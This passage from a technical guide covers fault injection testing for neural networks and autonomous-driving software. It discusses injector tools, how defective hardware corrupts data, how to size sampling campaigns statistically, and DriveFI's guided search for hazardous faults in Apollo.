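PyTorch, the other widely used framework, has its own injectors. PyTorchFI changes weights and neuron values in convolutional layers through hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls while data pass through the network. It requires no changes to the network or to PyTorch. TorchFI flips single bits in variables and activations, and enpheeph can work with several frameworks and with compressed networks.

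Testers can often corrupt a module's output with only a few lines of code that overwrite a variable at a chosen moment. This method is the quickest to set up and the easiest to explain to the engineers who own the module, but it requires access to the source code or to the messages between modules.

TensorFI works only with TensorFlow 1, and its successor TensorFI2 supports TensorFlow 2. Yu and colleagues list public code for most of these tools as of 2024, but the tools may not have been maintained in 2025 or 2026. Before choosing one, testers should check its latest release and whether it supports their framework and GPU. They should then inject a fault with an obvious effect, such as setting a whole layer to zero, and confirm that the output changes.

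### Failures that the tools leave out

Yu and colleagues surveyed 160 papers and code repositories and compared the failures recorded in AI systems with the faults that existing tools can inject. Across the six layers they compared, the tools cover 36 of 57 kinds of failure.

| Layer | Kinds of failure | Not covered | Examples of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that users call | 9 | 2 | Defective code, wrong configuration |
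| Model and its training | 10 | 0 | |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | 6 | 4 | Misused functions, poor performance |
| Toolkit, such as CUDA | 11 | 5 | Failed links between GPUs, use of freed memory |
| Platform that schedules jobs | 11 | 6 | Memory leaks, wrong access rights, competition for GPUs |
| Infrastructure | 10 | 4 | Out of memory, a GPU that loses its connection to the host |

These counts give rare and common failures equal weight, and some of the missing ones are common. Yu and colleagues cite a study of deep-learning jobs in which running out of GPU memory caused 65 per cent of the failures specific to deep learning. None of the infrastructure tools in their comparison injects that fault, although five tools inject bit flips.

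Testers can often inject a fault even when no tool supports it. A short script can fill a GPU's memory, and anyone can edit a configuration file. Testers who choose faults because a tool offers them may report good results for a system that fails for ordinary reasons.

### How defective hardware corrupts numbers

Many injectors flip a single random bit once. This is a reasonable model of a particle strike, but Tung and colleagues found that permanent defects corrupt values differently. They simulated wires stuck at 0 or 1 and examined about 600 million corrupted values. About 51 per cent were zeros, 48 per cent were other valid but wrong numbers, and only 1 per cent were infinity or NaN. Single-bit flips never accounted for more than 40 per cent of the valid but wrong numbers, and exponent bits were the least likely to flip.

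This weakens the case for range checks. A check for infinity and NaN would have caught one corrupted value in a hundred. A range check would also catch very large numbers, but a value only becomes that large if a bit flips in its exponent. Neither check would catch a value corrupted to zero, because zeros are normal in most networks.

The share of zeros may depend on the test programs. Their output memory started at zero, so a fault that stopped a calculation left a zero behind. In a program that reuses its memory, the same fault could leave an old result instead, which would be even harder to notice. A realistic campaign should include both kinds of program.

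The errors also came in groups. A GPU runs threads in batches that share circuits, so one defect could corrupt values at regular intervals, such as every 16th address. Faults in the control circuits often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of one processing block's output. Tung and colleagues therefore propose that software injectors draw the error type, the flipped bits and the spacing between errors from measured distributions instead of flipping one random bit.

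Real defective chips are harder to characterise. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 GPUs that had silently corrupted data in ByteDance's training clusters. Whether an error appeared depended on the routine, the number format and the input values. When engineers reran the work that had revealed the errors, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. One GPU's errors were smaller than 0.001. ECC error counts and temperature readings showed no sign of the defects.

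Standard synthetic tests missed more than 60 per cent of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Tung and colleagues used 63 small programs resembling those tests in their simulations, so the error patterns they measured come from defects that such programs can trigger. Other defects may behave differently.

Testers can use hardware that is known to be defective instead of simulating faults. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compares language models trained on faulty machines that a cloud provider had removed from service with models trained on healthy ones. The faults are real, but few testers have access to such machines, and those who do can't choose which faults they get.

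### How often hardware corrupts data in service

Most of the available field data come from large training clusters. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's report of training runs on 16,000 GPUs, in which hardware failed about every 2.78 hours. Silent data corruption on GPUs accounted for roughly 1.4 per cent of the failures, or one every 2.78 / 0.014 ≈ 199 hours (about eight days). Google reported a similar frequency in its TPU clusters, with one event every one to two weeks.

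One case of corruption every 199 hours across 16,000 GPUs is one case per 3.2 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a thousand GPUs running all year would have about three cases. The true rate is probably higher, because this figure includes only the corruption that engineers noticed and traced to a GPU.

Meta (2025) also reports about one silent-corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by radiation, but does not state the period. If the figure means the share of devices that are defective, a cluster of 16,000 devices would contain about 16 defective ones. That share can't be compared directly with the rate per GPU-hour, because one defective GPU can corrupt many jobs before anyone removes it.

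Any such rate depends on how thoroughly the operator tests. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), which describes Meta's use of AMD GPUs, reports that Meta's check caught more than twice as much silent corruption as the vendor's tool. The rate also depends on the hardware's age. At ByteDance, 25 per cent of the cases appeared in tests before deployment, and 40 per cent appeared about a year afterwards. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to gradual wear, and they found that a GPU's error rate typically rises once errors have begun.

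These figures suggest that a single random bit flip is a poor default for data-centre hardware. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) also describes silent corruption from transient faults as comparatively rare on the ground. A better model is a defective chip that repeatedly corrupts certain calculations. It is less clear whether this holds for a car's computer, because its chips run at different loads and temperatures.

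### Low-level faults or corrupted outputs

Injecting low-level faults requires fewer assumptions about how errors arise, but most of these faults have no visible effect. In the DriveFI experiments, only about one single-bit flip in 50 changed a driving command, and the rest gave no information about how the car copes with a wrong command. One reason so few faults have a visible effect is that the software recalculates its outputs 60 to 100 times a second, so a transient error has only about a hundredth of a second to do harm before new values replace it.

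If testers overwrite the command itself, every run starts with an error, but they have to assume that the error can arise. A network that cannot output a distance above 100 metres will not output 120, however badly its hardware fails. Real errors also tend to affect several outputs together. A fault deep in a perception network would probably change an object's distance, size and speed at once, and a monitor that compares them might detect the mismatch or miss it. Overwriting only the distance does not properly test which would happen.

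Testers can combine the two methods. They first inject low-level faults into the perception module alone, which takes little computation because it needs no driving simulator, and record the errors in its output. Then they inject errors of those sizes into the full system. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 bit flips change the module's distance estimate by more than 5 metres, and that 10 per cent of such errors cause a hazard in the simulator. If smaller errors cause none, the hazard rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000 flips. If testers injected bit flips into the full system instead, they would need about 10,000 simulated drives to see one hazard. With the combined method, a few hundred drives are enough for a rough estimate of the 10 per cent.

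This calculation is valid only if the fault affects the rest of the system entirely through the module's output. It misses a fault that also slows the computer down or damages another program's data. The record of each error should also include its duration and its relation to the other outputs, because using sizes alone would again produce unrealistic errors.

Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, first look for the layers of a perception network in which faults do the most damage, then inject faults only into those layers while a simulated car drives. They tested two lane-keeping functions on three kinds of road, each in daylight, at night and in rain. Their method needed up to 43.2 times less computing than testing every fault, and its results closely matched those from a set-up that included real hardware.

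The saving depends on choosing the right layers in the first step. That choice is based on damage to the network's output, which can be a poor predictor of hazards on the road. It would be sensible to also inject a small random sample of faults into the remaining layers. If those faults cause hazards, the first step has excluded too many layers.

### Single and repeated faults

An injected fault should occur as often as the real fault it imitates. A particle strike happens once, so corrupting a single value in a run is reasonable. A simulated defective GPU should produce an error every time the triggering calculation runs on that device. A simulated camera failure should last for the whole run.

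Injecting one fault per run makes results easier to explain, because if the run fails, that fault is very probably the cause. TensorFI can inject exactly one fault per run or give each operation a probability of failing. With a probability of 1 per cent and 200 operations, a run contains two faults on average, but about 13 per cent of runs contain none (0.99²⁰⁰), 27 per cent contain one, and 60 per cent contain two or more. If testers count all these runs together, they can't tell whether one fault is enough to cause a failure.

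Some systems fail only when two faults are present. If three computers vote on each command, the other two outvote a single faulty one, so injecting one fault at a time will only confirm that the voting works. The experiment also needs to cover the case where two computers make the same error and outvote the correct one. Testing every pair of faults is rarely possible, because 1,000 candidate faults form 499,500 pairs. The most useful pairs usually combine a fault in a component with a fault in the mechanism that is supposed to handle the component's failure. In the automatic brake, the camera might fail while the fallback already has an unnoticed dormant fault. A cause that affects several parts at once, such as a power dip or a bug in software that all three computers run, is also worth testing separately.

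### A procedure for choosing

The following steps use the automatic brake from the hazard analysis as an example.

1. Take one cause from the analysis and list the real faults that could produce it. For "the reported distance is too long", these might be a late message, a stray radar reflection, a tracking bug and a defective GPU.
2. Remove the faults that the hardware repairs before they reach the software. Put those with evidence from incident records or field data at the top of the list. Keep a rare fault if its consequences would be severe.
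3. Inject each fault just before the mechanism that should handle it. To test a plausibility check on the distance, corrupt the distance that enters it. To test a check for NaN inside the network, corrupt an activation. If the injection point comes after the mechanism, the run bypasses it. If it is far earlier, masking will waste most of the runs.
4. Choose several kinds of value. For the distance, these could be a small error, a large one, zero, and the last correct value repeated. Extreme values alone make a system with range checks look better than it is.
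5. Set the duration and repetition to match the real fault. Start with single faults, then add the pairs that could defeat a backup.
6. Run the system with the injector installed but no fault active, and compare it with a normal run. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring code to two defective GPUs, their error rates fell, probably because the code changed the timing. An injector can disturb a system in the same way.
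7. Record the faults left out and the reason for each. A fault that was too expensive to inject is still a risk, and someone who reads the results needs to know that nobody tested it.

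## Sizing and running the experiments

Once testers have chosen their faults, they have to decide how many to inject. The number they can inject depends on how much time and computing power each run takes, so it helps to set up the procedure for running them first and try it on a few faults.

### A campaign from start to finish

Testers first profile the normal workload by running the system without faults and recording which parts of the program execute, when the program reads each variable, and how long a run takes. The profile shows where a fault could have an effect and where the program would mask it.

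Testers then record golden runs of every scenario, using the same logging as for the injected runs. One golden run per scenario is enough only if repeated runs give identical results, so testers should check this before relying on a single run.

The next step is to write the fault plan, a file with one entry per injection. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, each entry gives the instruction or variable to corrupt, the time and the new value. For Apollo, 41 types of fault at 2,400 frames made 98,400 possible entries for one scenario. Testers should draw the whole plan at random before the first injection and save the random seed. If they choose faults as they go, they may stop when the results look good.

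The injector then works through the plan, usually with one entry per run. Every run needs the same outside inputs. When Alemzadeh and colleagues tested RAVEN II, a research surgical robot, they replayed a human operator's recorded movements instead of asking someone to repeat them.

The log should go to a different computer, because the fault may crash the one under test. Alemzadeh and colleagues sent theirs to a database on a remote machine. Even so, the fault either had no visible effect or stopped the system before the log was complete in most of their 2,146 runs.

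After each run, a reset restarts the programs, reloads the network's weights from a clean file and clears any data the system has stored, so that every run begins from the same state. If a corrupted weight stays in memory, every later run contains a second, unplanned fault. The RAVEN II robot has a physical start button, so Alemzadeh and colleagues added a relay that let their software start the robot without a person present.

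Finally, a program classifies each run by rules the testers wrote beforehand. Typical classes are no effect, masked error, detected error, crash or hang, and hazard. Runs with missing logs need their own class. If 1,000 runs include 30 hazards and 50 missing logs, the hazard rate is between 3 and 8 per cent. Dropping the 50 runs would give a single figure of 3.2 per cent, but a missing log may well be a sign of a serious failure.

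### What the log must contain

Someone who did not run the campaign should be able to reproduce a failure from its log alone. For the automatic brake, that requires the following.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Software and weights | Version of each program, checksum of the weights file |
| Hardware | GPU serial number, driver version |
| Scenario | Map, weather, starting positions and speeds, simulator version |
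| Random seeds | Seeds for the simulator, the network and the fault plan |
| Planned fault | Distance set to 120 m in frame 212, for one frame |
| Actual injection | Old value 38.6 m, new value 120 m, time of writing |
| Inputs and outputs | Sensor data, distance estimates and brake commands in every frame |
| True state | Positions and speeds from the simulator |
| Timing | Start and end of each control cycle, missed deadlines |
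| Events | Alarms, fallbacks, restarts, last message before a crash |

The planned fault and the actual injection need separate entries because they can differ. If the car crashes or finishes its route before frame 212, for example, the run contains no fault. The serial number is needed because a failure may come from one defective GPU instead of the injected fault.

The simplest approach is to keep an exact copy of the fault. *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* changed one weight of a driving network, saved the damaged network as a file and loaded it at the start of the run, so anyone with the file can inject the same fault. For a language-model agent, the log should also hold the full prompts, the replies from every tool and the settings that control how the model picks its words.

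### How many faults to inject

Suppose a list contains N faults and testers want to know what share of them causes a failure. They inject n faults drawn at random and use the share of failures in the sample as their estimate. If the true share is p, the standard error of this estimate is

√( p(1−p)/n × (N−n)/(N−1) )

The second factor is there because no fault is drawn twice. It shrinks to zero when the sample includes the whole list. The margin of error e is this standard error multiplied by a constant t, which is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence and 2.58 for 99 per cent. Solving for n gives

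n = N / (1 + e²(N−1) / (t²p(1−p)))

This formula comes from *Statistical Fault Injection* (Leveugle et al., 2009) and is widely used in testing neural networks. Since p is unknown before the campaign, testers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

For the 98,400 faults in one Apollo scenario, a margin of 1 percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, e²(N−1) is 9.84 and t²p(1−p) is 0.9604. The sample is 98,400 / (1 + 10.25), or about 8,750 faults. A run took 9 minutes, so one machine would need about 55 days. Other margins give very different costs:

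| Margin (percentage points) | Faults to inject | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 383 | 2.4 days |
| 1 | 8,750 | 55 days |
| 0.1 | 89,300 | 558 days |
| None (whole list) | 98,400 | 615 days |

Once the number of possible faults is much larger than the sample, it has little effect on the sample size required. Even with infinitely many possible faults, a margin of error of 1 percentage point requires a sample of only 9,604. Schmedding and colleagues drew 1,000 random faults for a margin of 3 points, although openpilot's network has 5.8 billion possible double-bit flips.

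The margin of error has to suit the failure rate. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues give the example, in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, of an estimated rate of 0.16 per cent with a margin of 5 percentage points. This establishes only that the true rate is between 0 and 5.16 per cent. But a margin of 0.1 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence would require injecting 48,542 faults from a list of 50,000, so sampling would save almost no work.

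That number is large because the formula assumes p = 0.5. If failures are rare, the real margin is much smaller than the planned one, and testers can recalculate it from their results. Random faults caused hazards in 2.6 per cent of Schmedding and colleagues' 1,000 openpilot runs. The planned margin of 3 points is larger than that estimate, but the recalculated margin is about 1 point, which puts the rate between 1.6 and 3.6 per cent. With only a few failures, the symmetrical margin is inaccurate and testers need an exact binomial interval. One accident in 1,000 runs is compatible with any rate from about 0.003 to 0.56 per cent.

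Ruospo and colleagues use this to stop early. They inject a batch of faults, recalculate the margin from the failures so far, and add another batch only if the margin is still too wide. For a margin of 0.01 points on two image-recognition networks, this needed about 66 and 90 per cent fewer faults than fixing the sample size in advance. The method needs a minimum sample, because if the first batch happens to contain no failures, putting p = 0 into the formula gives a margin of zero and the campaign stops after that batch.

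### When no run fails

A campaign without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1−p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n.

DriveFI's 2,400 runs with bit flips produced no hazards, so the bound is 3/2,400, and as many as one such fault in 800 could still be dangerous. The testers stopped at 800 runs per scenario because no hazards had occurred and each run took 5 minutes. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, they would have needed 30,000 runs without a hazard, or 104 days on one machine.

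The bound also applies only to the faults and scenes in the sample. The faults were transient bit flips, and the scenes came from three motorway drives in which the car never changed lanes and had no vehicle behind it. The bound does not cover a permanently defective GPU or a pedestrian in a town.

### Faults without effect and scenes in common

The number of runs can greatly overstate how much a campaign has tested. Only about 46 of those 2,400 bit flips changed a command to the car. When testing whether the car copes with a corrupted command, the sample size is therefore about 46, and the bound is about 6 per cent.

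Testers should plan for the number of runs in which the fault takes effect. If 40 per cent of faults take effect in a pilot and testers want 1,000 useful runs, they should inject 2,500 faults. They can also use the profile to remove faults that cannot have any effect, as long as they correct the failure rate afterwards. If they remove 70 per cent of the list and 5 per cent of the remaining faults cause a failure, the failure rate for the original list is 0.3 × 5 per cent, or 1.5 per cent.

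Runs in the same scene cause a different problem, because they tend to pass or fail together. On an empty road almost any fault is harmless, so the 800th run there adds little. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scene and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same scene. If ρ is only 0.01, 2,400 runs in three scenes are equivalent to about 267 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.125 to about 1.1 per cent. The same number of runs spread over 240 scenes is equivalent to about 2,200 independent runs. When nothing fails, testers can't calculate ρ from the failures, but can get a rough value from a measurement such as the smallest gap in each run.

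Testing every fault in the same scene makes the faults easier to compare. In their main experiments, Schmedding and colleagues gave every fault the same map, starting position, random seed and weather. The resulting rates apply only to a curved road on a cloudy day. A campaign meant to predict failures in service needs many scenes with a few faults in each, even if setting up the scenes takes more work than running them.

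### Runs that vary without a fault

Two runs of the same scenario can differ even without injected faults. Programs running in parallel may exchange messages in a different order, and a GPU may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. A fixed random seed doesn't control either of these. In Schmedding and colleagues' golden runs, which had no injected faults, openpilot crossed a lane line in 10 per cent of cases. With random faults, it did so in 23.4 per cent. Without the golden runs, the researchers might have attributed the full 23.4 per cent to the faults instead of the increase of 13.4 percentage points.

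Golden runs are also a sample, so the bound for zero failures applies to them. DriveFI's 50 golden runs per scenario contained no hazards, but the hazard rate without any fault could still be as high as about 6 per cent. A few hazards in 1,000 injected runs could therefore be ordinary variation. To check whether the fault matters, testers can repeat each failing run five times with the fault and five times without it. If the fault makes no difference and five of the ten repeats fail, the chance that those five are exactly the runs with the fault is 1 in 252.

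Smaller effects show up only when testers compare whole distributions, as DriveFI's testers did for the smallest distance to an obstacle and the largest distance from the lane centre. A permutation test can do this with few assumptions. Testers calculate the difference between the averages of the injected and golden runs, then shuffle the labels "injected" and "golden" thousands of times, recalculating the difference each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

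Such comparisons need enough runs both with and without the fault. If the smallest gap has a standard deviation of 1 metre across golden runs, and a fault reduces it by 0.3 metres on average, testers need about 175 golden runs and 175 runs with the fault for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change.

The sample-size formula also changes if the same fault sometimes causes a failure and sometimes doesn't, because injecting every fault once no longer gives the exact failure rate. Testers should then treat the list of faults as infinite, which raises the sample needed for a 1-point margin from 8,750 to 9,604. For estimating the overall rate, testing a new fault is generally better than repeating an old one. Testers repeat a fault to find out whether it caused a particular failure.

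Language models normally pick each token (a word or part of a word) at random from several likely ones, which adds a lot of variation between runs. Testers can remove this variation by making the model always take the most likely token. Huang, Di and Li (2026) did this in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, so that any change in the answer came from the injected bit flip. This is the right choice for tracing how an error spreads. But if the product will pick tokens at random, testers need a second set of runs with the product's own settings to measure its failure rate.

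### Separate samples for layers and bits

A random sample of the whole fault list gives a good estimate of the overall failure rate, even though some faults are far more dangerous than others, because every draw has the same chance of picking a dangerous one. It gives a poor estimate for any small part of the network, because few of the sampled faults fall there. *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) shows this on ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network. Estimating the overall failure rate to within 1 percentage point at 99 per cent confidence requires 16,625 faults, but only 27 of them fall in the first layer, where the margin of error is about 25 points in the worst case.

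To solve this, they divided the list into strata, one for each bit position in each layer, and sampled each one separately. With p = 0.5 everywhere, this takes 4.9 million injections, or 28 per cent of the list. They reduced that to 207,837 by estimating p for each bit in advance from how far a flip moves the weights. Flipping the lowest fraction bit hardly changes a weight, so p is close to zero and a small sample is enough. To check the method, they injected all 17.2 million faults, which took 37 days. The average margin of error for a layer was 0.08 points.

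Testers need to weight each stratum's failure rate by its share of the possible faults before combining the results. Suppose flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number causes a failure 60 per cent of the time and flipping any other bit does so 0.1 per cent of the time. The overall rate is 60/32 + 0.1 × 31/32, or about 2 per cent. If testers inject equal numbers of faults into the two groups and pool the results without weighting, they get about 30 per cent.

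A fault injection tool can introduce the same mistake. The first of ResNet-20's 20 layers holds 0.16 per cent of the weights. A tool that picks a layer at random and then a weight within it would put 5 per cent of the faults in that layer, about 31 times the layer's share of the weights. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) describes a setting that makes the chance of picking a layer proportional to its size.

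Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, divide the list further, by the value that the fault corrupts, because the effect of a flip depends on it. For each layer and bit, their program splits the range of normal values into intervals in which a flip has a similar effect, and gives interval k a number of injections proportional to

W_k √( r_k(1−r_k) )

W_k is the share of normal values in the interval, and r_k is a risk score between 0 and 1, calculated from how much the flip changes the number. Common intervals with an uncertain outcome therefore get the most injections.

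On ResNet8, a small network, the method needed 34,934 injections into activations and took 28 minutes. An earlier method that sampled by layer and bit needed 740,354 injections and more than 7 hours. When Bires and colleagues compared the newer method with injecting every fault, its errors stayed within the 1-point target. Across five networks, it needed 44.9 times fewer injections into activations on average, and 72.1 times fewer in the best case. For weights, it needed 11.2 times fewer injections on average.

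The risk score is a guess about which flips matter, and 28 of the 88 settings that Bires and colleagues tried missed the 1-point target for at least one bit in one layer. The moderate settings they recommend all met it, but they could check against the full list only on the smallest network. They tested single-bit flips in 32-bit numbers, so the savings may not carry over to the grouped errors of a defective GPU.

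A driving simulator that takes minutes per run could not complete even 35,000 injections in a reasonable time. Stratified sampling still helps, for example by sampling frames with a small safety margin more heavily and weighting the results afterwards. Hegde and colleagues warn that plain sampling may not identify the most vulnerable components. A guided search for dangerous faults finds more of them, but the share of its injections that cause hazards is not an estimate of the failure rate.

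### When the injector causes the failure

Alemzadeh and colleagues first built their injector from a debugger, which stopped the robot's control program at a breakpoint, changed a variable and let the program continue. The control program has one millisecond to calculate the next movement and exchange data with the motor electronics. The pause made the program miss that deadline, so the calculations failed and the instruments vibrated and moved when they should not have. A tester who looked only at these movements would have wrongly attributed them to the corrupted value.

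They solved the problem by compiling the injection code into the control program, which added almost no delay. DriveFI did the same for module outputs, with no noticeable difference in running time. But testers need the source code and have to rebuild the program. A debugger is still suitable for parts of the system without strict deadlines.

Some delay from the injector is often acceptable. Huang and colleagues' injector slows a language model by about 10 to 15 per cent, which doesn't change its answers, but the same delay could cause a timeout in an agent that abandons slow calls. Simulators that wait for the driving software before advancing the clock hide such delays, so a test of deadlines has to run in real time.

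Before the campaign and during it, testers should make these checks:

- Inject a fault that changes nothing. The injector reads the variable and writes the same value back, with the same trigger and mechanism as a real injection. The results should match the golden runs. On RAVEN II, this would have produced the vibration without any wrong value. Running the system with an idle injector would have missed it, because the program never stops at a breakpoint that isn't set.
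- Compare the length of every control cycle with and without the injector. Unless the fault is meant to cause a delay, treat a run in which the injector breaks a deadline as invalid.
- Read the variable back after writing to it, and count the runs in which the trigger never occurred.
- Do a golden run after every 50 or 100 injections. If it differs from the earlier ones by more than they differ from each other, the reset may be leaving something behind.
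- Ask a colleague to reproduce several failures on another machine from the logs alone.
- Classify a random sample of runs by hand, including some that the program marked as harmless.
- Compare the number of classified runs with the number of entries in the fault plan, and account for every missing one.

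## Searching for the rare faults that cause accidents

Random sampling works well for estimating a failure rate but poorly for finding rare, dangerous faults. If a share p of the faults on a list is critical, a tester who draws at random needs 1/p runs on average to find the first one, and about 3/p runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If one fault in 1,000 is critical, the tester needs 1,000 and 3,000 runs respectively, and in nearly all of them the car drives on without an accident.

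Finding most of the critical faults takes much longer. If a tester draws faults at random without repeats, injecting 90 per cent of the list finds, on average, 90 per cent of the critical faults. If the draws can repeat, n draws from a list of N faults find a share of about 1 − e^(−n/N), so about 37 per cent of the critical faults remain undiscovered after N draws.

A guided search uses knowledge about the system to choose which faults to inject. That knowledge can come from a model of the car, a hazard analysis, the network's gradients or the results of earlier runs.

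### How DriveFI selects faults

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a search for moments when one wrong value in one frame is enough to endanger a safe car. It defines the set of critical faults as

F_crit = { f : δ > 0 and δ̂_do(f) ≤ 0 }

Here δ is the safety potential in the golden run (the distance available minus the stopping distance), and δ̂_do(f) is its predicted value after fault f. The first condition excludes frames in which the car was already unsafe without the fault. The second value is a prediction because the fault has not yet been simulated at this stage. The search has seven steps.

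1. Run each scenario without faults and store the variables in every frame, including the tracked objects, the car's speed, the planner's raw commands and the final throttle, brake and steering commands.
2. Build a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. DriveFI copies the arrows from the data flow of the driving software. Perception points to the planner's commands, those point to the final commands, and the final commands point to the car's motion in the next frame. The diagram covers three consecutive frames.
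3. Train the network on golden runs and on runs with random faults. Each variable follows a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables pointing to it, and training sets the weights. The random faults are necessary because some variables hardly change in normal driving.
4. Take one fault in one frame and treat it as an intervention. This means fixing the corrupted variable at its faulty value and deleting the arrows that lead into it.
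5. Predict the next state. Variables that the fault cannot influence keep their golden values. The network supplies the most probable speed, heading and steering angle, and the equations of motion supply the position.
6. Recalculate the stopping distance and the safety potential. Keep the fault if the result is zero or below.
7. Inject each selected fault into the full driving simulator, one per run.

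Step 4 deletes the arrows leading into the brake command to prevent a false inference. In ordinary driving, hard braking usually goes with an obstacle ahead, so a network trained on that driving would infer an obstacle if it treated the injected command as an ordinary observation. But a command written by the injector is not evidence of an obstacle. The arrows leading out of the brake command remain, so the network still models the command's effect on the car.

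Suppose the car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second with a safety potential of 1 metre, and the network has learned that each frame changes the speed by 0.7 × throttle − 0.14 metres per second (the coefficients are invented). At the golden throttle of 0.2, the speed stays constant. A fault that sets the throttle to 0.6 adds 0.28 metres per second, which lengthens the stopping distance by about 1.6 metres if the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The safety potential falls to −0.6 metres, so DriveFI selects the fault. DriveFI would skip the same fault in a frame with a safety potential of 20 metres.

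The model is crude because it treats every relation as linear and assumes that the relations never change during a drive. It also predicts only one frame ahead, so it can miss an error that builds up over several frames, as the smoothed distance error did in the example of the following car. Step 7 exposes a wrong selection after only one simulator run, but a wrong rejection goes undetected.

### What DriveFI found

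The testers ran the search on Apollo in three town scenarios of 2,400 frames each. Any of 41 types of fault could be injected at each frame, which made 295,200 possible faults. DriveFI selected 561 of them, and 460 of those (82 per cent) caused a hazard in the simulator. The median of the smallest distance to an obstacle was 0.32 metres, compared with 11.19 metres in the fault-free runs.

Most of the selected faults affected one of three variables. Throttle commands accounted for 24 per cent, the input to the controller that smooths those commands for 18 per cent, and the obstacle's class after sensor fusion for 15 per cent. DriveFI never selected 56 per cent of the fault types. One of these was a wrong obstacle class from the camera alone, probably left out because the fusion step can correct it with laser scanner data.

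DriveFI selected faults according to the traffic. When a pedestrian first appeared, it selected faults that removed the pedestrian from the car's model of the world, and when the car began to brake, it selected faults that made the car accelerate. In one scenario, it also selected faults that erased the lane markings or corrupted the steering on bends where there was no car ahead to follow. It found nothing in the scenario where all other vehicles stayed in another lane.

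The 460 hazards came from only 68 frames, so they are not 460 separate weaknesses. At 7.5 frames per second, 68 frames is about 9 seconds out of 16 minutes of driving. These frames have 68 × 41 = 2,788 possible faults, of which at least 16 per cent are hazardous, compared with 0.16 per cent of the whole list. Choosing the right frames therefore raised the success rate about a hundredfold, and choosing which faults to inject in them raised it another fivefold. A tester without a Bayesian network could probably get much of the benefit by injecting random faults whenever the safety margin is small. The DriveFI paper compares its search only with random injection, so it doesn't show how much the network adds to that simpler rule.

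### How large the speed-up is

The published speed-up of 3,690 comes from dividing 615 days, the time needed to simulate every fault on the list for one scenario, by the 4 hours DriveFI took to select its faults. But those 4 hours covered three scenarios, and the testers then needed about 54 hours to simulate the selected faults. Including that simulation time gives a smaller ratio.

| What the comparison includes | Whole list | Guided search | Ratio |
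|---|---|---|---|
| One list; selection only | 615 days | 4 hours | 3,690 |
| One list; selection and simulation | 615 days | 58 hours | About 250 |
| Three lists; selection and simulation | 1,845 days | 58 hours | About 760 |
| Three lists; 9 minutes for every run | 1,845 days | 88 hours | About 500 |
| The same, with training runs | 1,845 days | 211 to 396 hours | About 110 to 210 |

The third row is the fairest use of the published times. The fourth is included because the 561 runs took 54 hours, or less than 6 minutes each, while the estimate for the whole list assumes 9 minutes per run. The difference may be because runs that end in a collision finish sooner.

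The last row adds the random injections that trained the network. The testers repeated each fault 20 to 50 times, so they made 820 to 2,050 runs if they did this once for each of the 41 types. Schmedding and colleagues also note that Bayesian fault injection relies on large numbers of random experiments. A tester who has already done those runs for another purpose doesn't need to count them, and later searches on the same software may be able to reuse the trained network. Even the lowest ratio is a large saving, but DriveFI finds an unknown share of the hazardous faults on the list, while exhaustive injection would find them all.

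### What the random baseline sampled

The DriveFI paper contrasts the 460 hazards from its guided search with several weeks of random injection that found none. The best-documented part of the random injection is a set of 2,400 bit flips in a graphics processor. Those runs used DriveAV on motorways, whereas the guided search used Apollo in towns with pedestrians. The testers couldn't run the bit-flip injector on Apollo because it needed a different driver version. Because the two campaigns differed in software, traffic and type of fault, the lack of hazards in one is weak evidence of how hard the hazards in the other were to find.

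A fair baseline would draw faults at random from the same 295,200. If 460 of them are hazardous, each draw has a probability of 0.00156 of selecting one, so about 1,900 draws would find at least one with 95 per cent probability. At 9 minutes per draw, this would take 12 days.

The testers did inject random single-frame faults into Apollo's outputs, and again found no hazards. They report 5,000 random experiments in total. Subtracting the 2,400 bit flips leaves 2,600, divided between two driving systems and between single and repeated faults. If a quarter of these were single-frame faults in Apollo, there were 650 such experiments. On average, that many would produce one hazard, with a 36 per cent chance of producing none, so finding none would not be surprising.

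The better evidence for DriveFI is its success rate. It took about 7.6 minutes to find each hazard, including selection and simulation, while random draws from the same lists would take about 640 runs, or four days, per hazard.

Nobody knows how many critical faults DriveFI missed, because the testers never ran the lists in full. They could have estimated the number by injecting a random sample of the 294,639 rejected faults. If about 1,900 runs produced no hazard, they could be 95 per cent confident that DriveFI had found at least half of the hazardous faults. To establish that it had found 90 per cent, they would need about 17,300 runs, which would take 108 days. A quicker check is to inject the rejected faults with a predicted safety potential just above zero, since a small prediction error is most likely to have misclassified these as safe. This check can reveal that the search misses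 faults, but not how many.

### Triggers from a hazard analysis

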